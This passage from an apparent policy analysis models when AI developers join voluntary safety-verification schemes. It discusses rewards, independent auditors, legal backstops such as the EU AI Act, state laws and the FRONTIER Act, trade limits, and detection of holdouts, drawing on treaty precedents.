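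The three researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

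Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and an employee can mishandle it even when talking to a legitimate evaluator. OpenAI remained in all four voluntary schemes, so anyone who measured its cooperation by membership would have seen no change.

Other employees may become more cautious whichever account is right. This matters because whistleblowers and staff interviews are among the few verification methods that are ready to use. Suppose that 20 employees know about a violation and each independently has a 12% chance of telling inspectors. The chance that at least one tells them is 92%, but it falls to 46% if each employee's chance falls to 3%.

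Under the participation model, such a fall would also lead more firms to join. If d depends entirely on what employees tell inspectors, a fall from 0.92 to 0.46 raises membership in the ten-firm example from four to nine. Inspectors would then be expected to catch 1.03 of the 2.75 violations, or 37%. Near-universal uptake can therefore be a sign that firms have little to fear from the checks.

### When high uptake is enough

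High uptake works best when a rule concerns common, correctable faults. If an agreement requires developers to test their models before release, and members' models serve nearly all users, inspecting the members protects nearly all users. A few firms staying out would leave a small gap, since a fault in a model that few people use does limited damage. High uptake helps less with rules on dangerous capabilities, because one person with a dangerous model may be enough to cause a disaster.

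A cap on computation also requires that no firm or group of firms outside the scheme be able to obtain enough chips for a forbidden run. At a cap of 10²⁷ operations, this condition could conceivably be met, but at the end of 2025 it would have required all five of the largest developers to join, along with any other company that could gather 230,000 chips. Verifiers would need to count chips as well as signatures, and repeat the count as the world's stock grew. At 10²⁴ operations, or for rules on research, no plausible level of voluntary uptake would be enough.

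Members would also have to open their internal models, their rented chips and all the sites where a violation could happen to inspectors. Inspectors would need that access for as long as the agreement lasted, and any member that left would have to give the others enough notice to respond. Employees would need to be able to speak to inspectors without risking their jobs. A firm that planned a violation would have the strongest reasons to resist each of these terms, so a scheme that insisted on them might not keep its high uptake.

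Finally, high uptake can be enough for a limited time if the members are well ahead of everyone else. If firms outside the scheme need a year to match a dangerous capability that members have agreed not to develop, the world gains a year to prepare defences or pass laws. But the best open-weight models were only about two to seven months behind in late 2026, depending on the measure, and few governments could pass an inspection law in that time.

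## What can be done about firms that stay out?

A firm decides whether to join by comparing what it gains with what it risks, and governments, customers and suppliers can change both. In the model of participation, a firm joins if its violation propensity is below (B − C) / (d × L). That version leaves out what can happen to a firm outside the scheme. Including it, the threshold becomes

v\* = (B − C + S) / (d × L − d₀ × L₀)

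S is what a firm loses simply by being outside, such as customers or supplies. d₀ is the chance that someone catches an outsider breaking the rules, and L₀ is what the outsider then loses.

With strict inspection in the ten-firm example, B − C is 11, d is 0.8 and L is 50. If firms that stay out face no consequences, the threshold is 0.275 and five firms join. Inspectors then catch an expected 0.60 violations per period, out of an expected 2.75 across all ten firms. All ten firms join only if the threshold exceeds 0.50.

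### Rewards for joining

The simplest remedy is to raise B. In the example, B − C would have to rise from 11 to just over 20, so a reward of 9.2 for each member would be enough. The rewards would cost 92 in total and catch 1.60 more violations, at about 58 each. Half the money would go to the five firms that would have joined anyway.

Governments rarely pay firms to join, but they can offer lighter scrutiny. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on its code of practice says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they are following the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

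The Commission gave this reward before it had checked anything. The AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That was reasonable for a code published only weeks earlier, but a firm that only wanted to be known as a signatory could have signed on the same terms. The Commission can monitor firms after they sign, and firms can withdraw at any time.

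Protection from lawsuits is a more targeted reward because it is worth most to the firms that expect to cause harm. If an outside firm pays an average of 20 in damages for each violation and membership removes this liability, then at d = 0.8 joining costs a firm 40 × v in expected penalties and saves it 20 × v in damages. The threshold doubles to 0.55 and all ten firms join.

But if inspectors catch only 40% of violations, a member's expected penalty is also 20 × v, the same amount the protection saves it. Breaking the rules then costs a firm as much inside the scheme as outside, so the scheme adds no deterrence, and victims have lost their right to sue.

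American states have begun to consider this kind of bargain. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut enacted a milder version, a pilot in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers. According to AI Frontiers, their certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely, so a certified firm would still have reason to avoid causing harm.

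Customers could reward members too, as they seem to have done with the environmental standard ISO 14001. There is little sign of this in AI yet. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a report on a workshop in February 2026, lists market advantage, legal protection and insurance cover as possible incentives for developers. Fathom campaigns for private verification, so it has reason to be optimistic, but it reports that industry demand for independent checks is still too weak to support a large market. A government could create some demand by buying AI systems only from members.

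Rewards work badly when checks are weak, as the TRUSTe privacy seal showed. A scheme that plans to offer valuable rewards should therefore make its inspections strict before introducing them, and accept low uptake until then.

### Who should choose the auditor?

Evidence from outside AI supports the objection that AI Frontiers raised to letting developers hire their own inspectors.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. The randomly assigned auditors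 were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

A second team could repeat an auditor's tests on an AI model, provided the company kept the version the first team tested. Staff interviews and site visits would be harder to repeat.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, includes some of these safeguards. It would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, a verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A wider group of companies would need a simpler annual audit. The developer could not make payment for that audit depend on the result, and neither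 the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other.

However, the developer would still choose its verifier. A strict verifier could lose a client at once, while a lenient one would risk its licence only if a failure was discovered, perhaps years later. Having the licensing department assign verifiers at random would remove the pressure to be lenient without changing much else in the bill.

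AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses a developer's risk also pays for mistakes. Suppose each violation causes insured damage of 100. An insurer that cannot tell the ten firms apart charges each the average expected cost, 27.5. The firm with a violation propensity of 0.05 would pay only 5 if it could prove its record, so it has reason to let the insurer inspect it. The next firm then has the same reason, and the premium for firms that refuse inspection keeps rising.

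An insurer has money at stake, so it is less likely than an ordinary customer to overlook a firm's refusal to be verified. But insurers can only price risks they can estimate, and no insurer could pay for the worst disasters an AI agreement might aim to prevent.

Both reforms raise d, which leads more risky firms to stay out of a purely voluntary scheme. Independent auditors therefore help most where firms must accept some auditor.

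### Legal duties for firms that refuse

A backstop binds holdouts and makes joining more attractive by raising d₀ and L₀. If outsiders lose as much as members when caught, a d₀ just above 0.36 is enough to bring in all ten firms in the example, even though d is 0.8 for members.

Under the Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act, a company that refuses the code of practice must show by other adequate means that it complies with the law. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its obligations, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what the company is doing.

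Meta refused to sign the code on these terms, perhaps because it expected the extra requests to be less of a burden than the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $200 billion, the maximum fine is $6 billion.

American law offers less. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with California supplying the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. The table compares them with the EU's law and the federal bill.

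| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Developers it reaches | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Any that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties normally above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can demand information and test models |
| California SB 53 | In force since January | Those training a model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | None required |
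| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | A bill, in House committee when last reported | Those training a model above 10²⁶ operations; audits depend on revenue and spending | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest |

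New York and California earlier came close to requiring outside checks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that New York's bill originally required third-party assessment but lost that requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. Such a law has the same weakness as a shallow treaty, because most of the firms it binds were already doing what it requires.

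Illinois went further with a law that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The rule on internal models covers work that a voluntary scheme could easily miss, though the companies write the summaries themselves.

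The three state laws and the EU's do not limit how much computation a developer may use. They would help a verifier check a testing rule or expose a dishonest safety report, but a holdout that exceeded an agreed cap on training computation would not break any of them by doing so.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

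The bill has three tiers:

- **Every developer** that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it released one and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- **Large developers** would also need a public safety framework and an annual audit of whether they follow it. They are those with revenue above $50 million over three years and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development.
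- **Very large developers** would need a licensed verifier with access to staff, systems and unredacted records, reporting to the government at least every six months. This tier starts at revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of $10 billion over the same period.

The verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary could then suspend a model's development or use for up to 90 days, and could renew the order only with new evidence. This would be the first federal power to stop a training run because of such a risk.

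The federal fine could accumulate at $1 million a day, whereas California's penalties stop at $1 million per violation. A developer that broke a duty throughout a 100-day training run could be fined up to $100 million. The example run above 10²⁷ operations would cost about $4 billion in rented chips, so the fine would add up to 2.5%. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, which over 100 days would be $1 billion, or about a quarter of the price of the run. A wilful violation would be a crime.

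The bill could also remove some of the existing backstop. It would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. Companies would then have one set of rules, but if the federal government enforced them weakly, states could not add their own rules to compensate. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law.

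### Foreign firms and newcomers under these laws

These laws define developers by what they train, earn or sell, not by where they are based. A Chinese company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same duties there as Meta. Alibaba's revenue is far above the thresholds in the American state laws, so it would count as a large developer if it did business in those states and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a foreign company with American customers.

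A regulator can enforce its rules against a foreign company that has assets or customers to lose, by fining it or threatening to exclude it from the market. It can do little to a company that trains a model abroad for its own use.

The revenue tests also leave out some domestic firms. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no product to sell. If its revenue stayed below $50 million, the FRONTIER Act would not require it to be audited, however much it spent. It would also have no release to report on, so its main duty would be to report critical incidents. The sponsors meant the bill to spare small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Congressman Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on a handful of companies, not start-ups.

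The computation threshold could also miss a growing number of dangerous models over time. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, but the bill lets officials raise the threshold and not lower it.

### Minimum-participation clauses

Members of a scheme may fear that they will bear its burdens while their rivals ignore it. A minimum-participation clause reduces this fear by binding nobody until enough firms have signed. In the earlier example, violations by outsiders drove four of the five members out of the scheme. If the agreement had required eight signatures before it took effect, it would never have bound those firms while half the industry remained free.

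The clause protects B from erosion but gives a risky firm no new reason to sign. With the threshold at 0.275, five firms would sign, and the agreement would not take effect because it would need three more.

Treaties have had both results. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It took effect in January 1989. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and took effect in April 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named countries. It is still not in force because several of them, including the United States, China and India, have never ratified it.

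If an agreement can take effect only once every important party joins, any one of them can block it, including the one most likely to break it. An AI scheme could require that its members together hold a minimum share of computing power, as the Montreal Protocol did with consumption, so that many small firms could not stand in for a few large ones. Its designers would also have to decide whether a single absent firm could make the agreement worthless, since each of the five largest developers had enough chips for a forbidden training run.

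### Trade limits on outsiders

Both successful treaties also made it costly to stay out. From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and they later restricted exports and trade in goods such as refrigerators. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and consumption of the chemicals has fallen by more than 98%.

The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade limits much of the credit, but other factors also helped. From 1990, rich members paid into a fund that helped developing countries switch chemicals, and China and India joined only after that. Chemical companies had also found substitutes. The protocol therefore raised both S and B while C was falling, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

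The Chemical Weapons Convention bans members from trading certain industrial chemicals with non-members, which gave American companies a reason to want the US to ratify it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the body behind Responsible Care, warned that staying out could cost the industry up to $600 million a year in exports. The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

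The treaty now has 193 members, but the trade limits have not persuaded Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join, as their reasons for staying out are military. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and a threat of American air strikes. The treaty's investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for further chemical attacks, so pressure that gets a violator to join may not make it comply.

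For AI, computing power is the obvious thing to restrict. A few companies design nearly all the advanced chips, and a few cloud companies rent out most of them. Governments could forbid these companies to sell to developers outside the scheme. In the example, if a developer lost 10 by being cut off, the threshold would rise to 0.525 and every firm would join.

American export controls show how firms might get around such a ban. Smuggling has weakened the controls, and developers in China also have Chinese-made chips. The controls may have slowed these developers, but they have not stopped them from competing.

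Trade limits also punish firms for refusing inspection whatever their reason, so a careful firm protecting a secret loses as much as a reckless one. Private suppliers that agreed among themselves to cut off an outsider could break competition law, so a government would probably have to impose the ban. A government willing to do that could usually make inspection compulsory for its own firms, so trade limits are most useful against foreign firms, which it cannot inspect.

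### Looking without asking

Third parties can learn something about a holdout without its consent, which raises d₀. In the example, suppose they catch one in five violations by holdouts, and a holdout that is caught loses as much as a member would. The threshold rises to 0.367 and seven firms join. Inspectors catch 1.12 violations inside the scheme and third parties catch 0.27 outside it. The total, 1.39, is more than double the 0.60 that inspectors catch when nobody watches the holdouts.

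**Chip records.** Chip makers, customs officers and cloud companies know who bought or rented large numbers of chips. Their records can show that a holdout has enough chips for a forbidden run, but not what it did with them. Because a few companies own most of the chips, a scheme's operators could learn about many outsiders from members that rent them chips. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have imposed duties on computing providers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers.

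Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, so a verifier can use them to estimate the size of a large data centre. The images cannot show whether the data centre is running a forbidden training run or serving a chatbot to millions of customers. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. They negotiated a visit, and in May 1999 inspectors found empty tunnels. Images can help a verifier decide where to ask for access, but at Kumchang-ri only the visit settled the question.

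**Intelligence.** Spies and intercepted messages can reveal a facility's purpose as well as its existence, but governments rarely publish the evidence, and other countries may not believe their claims. A private verifier would usually have no access to this intelligence. Intelligence agencies would probably be most useful for finding secret sites abroad, which no other method can reach.

**Whistleblowers.** If 20 employees of a holdout know of a violation, d₀ reaches 20% when each has a 1.1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The law can make reports more likely without the company's agreement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois act creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. California protects them too, but according to CSIS the RAISE Act does not. The FRONTIER Act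 would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the government.

Exposure can also change a holdout's mind. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed a secret uranium enrichment site at Natanz. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003. It was under heavy diplomatic pressure, and the American invasion of Iraq must have affected its thinking, but it also had less to hide.

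The best example of detection without consent comes from the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical whose production should have ended in 2010, had been rising since 2012. Measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. China was a member of the protocol, but its own reports had not revealed the problem. The scientists could sample the air without permission, but data centres release nothing that shows what kind of model they are training.

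Detection has a further limit under a purely voluntary scheme. A firm that has not accepted a computation cap breaks no rule by exceeding it, so exposure may do it little harm. The formula multiplies d₀ by L₀, so if L₀ is close to zero, even perfect surveillance will not lead any firm to join, though it could still warn governments in time to act.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Best evidence | Main weakness |
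|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Raises B | Customers' demand for ISO 14001; wide uptake of the European code | Attracts firms that want only the badge if checks are weak |
| Independent choice of auditors | Raises d | The Gujarat experiment | Drives away risky firms unless they must accept an auditor |
| Legal backstop | Raises d₀ and L₀ | Meta refused the European code but kept its legal duties | Misses firms below the thresholds and foreign firms with no local business |
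| Minimum-participation clause | Stops rivals eroding B | Two major treaties took effect with one | A required party can block the agreement |
| Trade limits | Raises S | Universal membership of the Montreal Protocol | Smuggling and substitutes; careful holdouts suffer too |
| Detection without consent | Raises d₀ | The CFC-11 discovery | Shows chips and buildings, seldom what they compute |

The remedies work better together. Rewards and trade limits bring in more firms, so d can be raised without emptying the scheme. Regulators can use detection to decide where to apply a backstop, so that firms face consequences when they are detected. The backstop is the hardest remedy to replace because it is the only one that still applies to a firm that has decided no reward is worth an inspection.

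### Starting with volunteers

Many who want compulsory inspection still see a voluntary scheme as a useful first step, because verifiers get practice and legislators can copy what worked. For example, most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already published audited accounts before Congress made audits compulsory for listed companies generally in 1934.

AI regulation has followed a similar path. Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety policies, and California later required something close to this of large developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a research institute generally sceptical of regulation, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dunne expects developers to apply the strictest state standard wherever they operate, as many companies did with European privacy law.

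Members may also come to support mandatory audits. A firm that already pays for audits loses little if the law requires them, and gains if its less careful rivals must pay too. In the earlier example, every member lost 3 from each violation by an outsider, so five members facing two such violations a period would together lose 30 and have good reason to lobby for a law.

But a voluntary scheme can delay a law as well as prepare for one. Legislators may feel less urgency when they hear that the largest companies have signed an accord. Firms that drafted the voluntary rules will also have a strong influence on the compulsory ones. According to CSIS, two states removed the audit requirements from their bills before passing them, which suggests how a law can be weakened to match the voluntary rules.

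The risk is smaller if the voluntary scheme has a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission could have imposed common rules if the code of practice had not been ready or adequate by August 2025. In the United States, Congress could similarly provide that compulsory audits begin on a fixed date unless every developer above a certain amount of computing power has accepted equivalent inspections by then. Firms would know the consequence of refusing before they decided, and holdouts could not gain by waiting.
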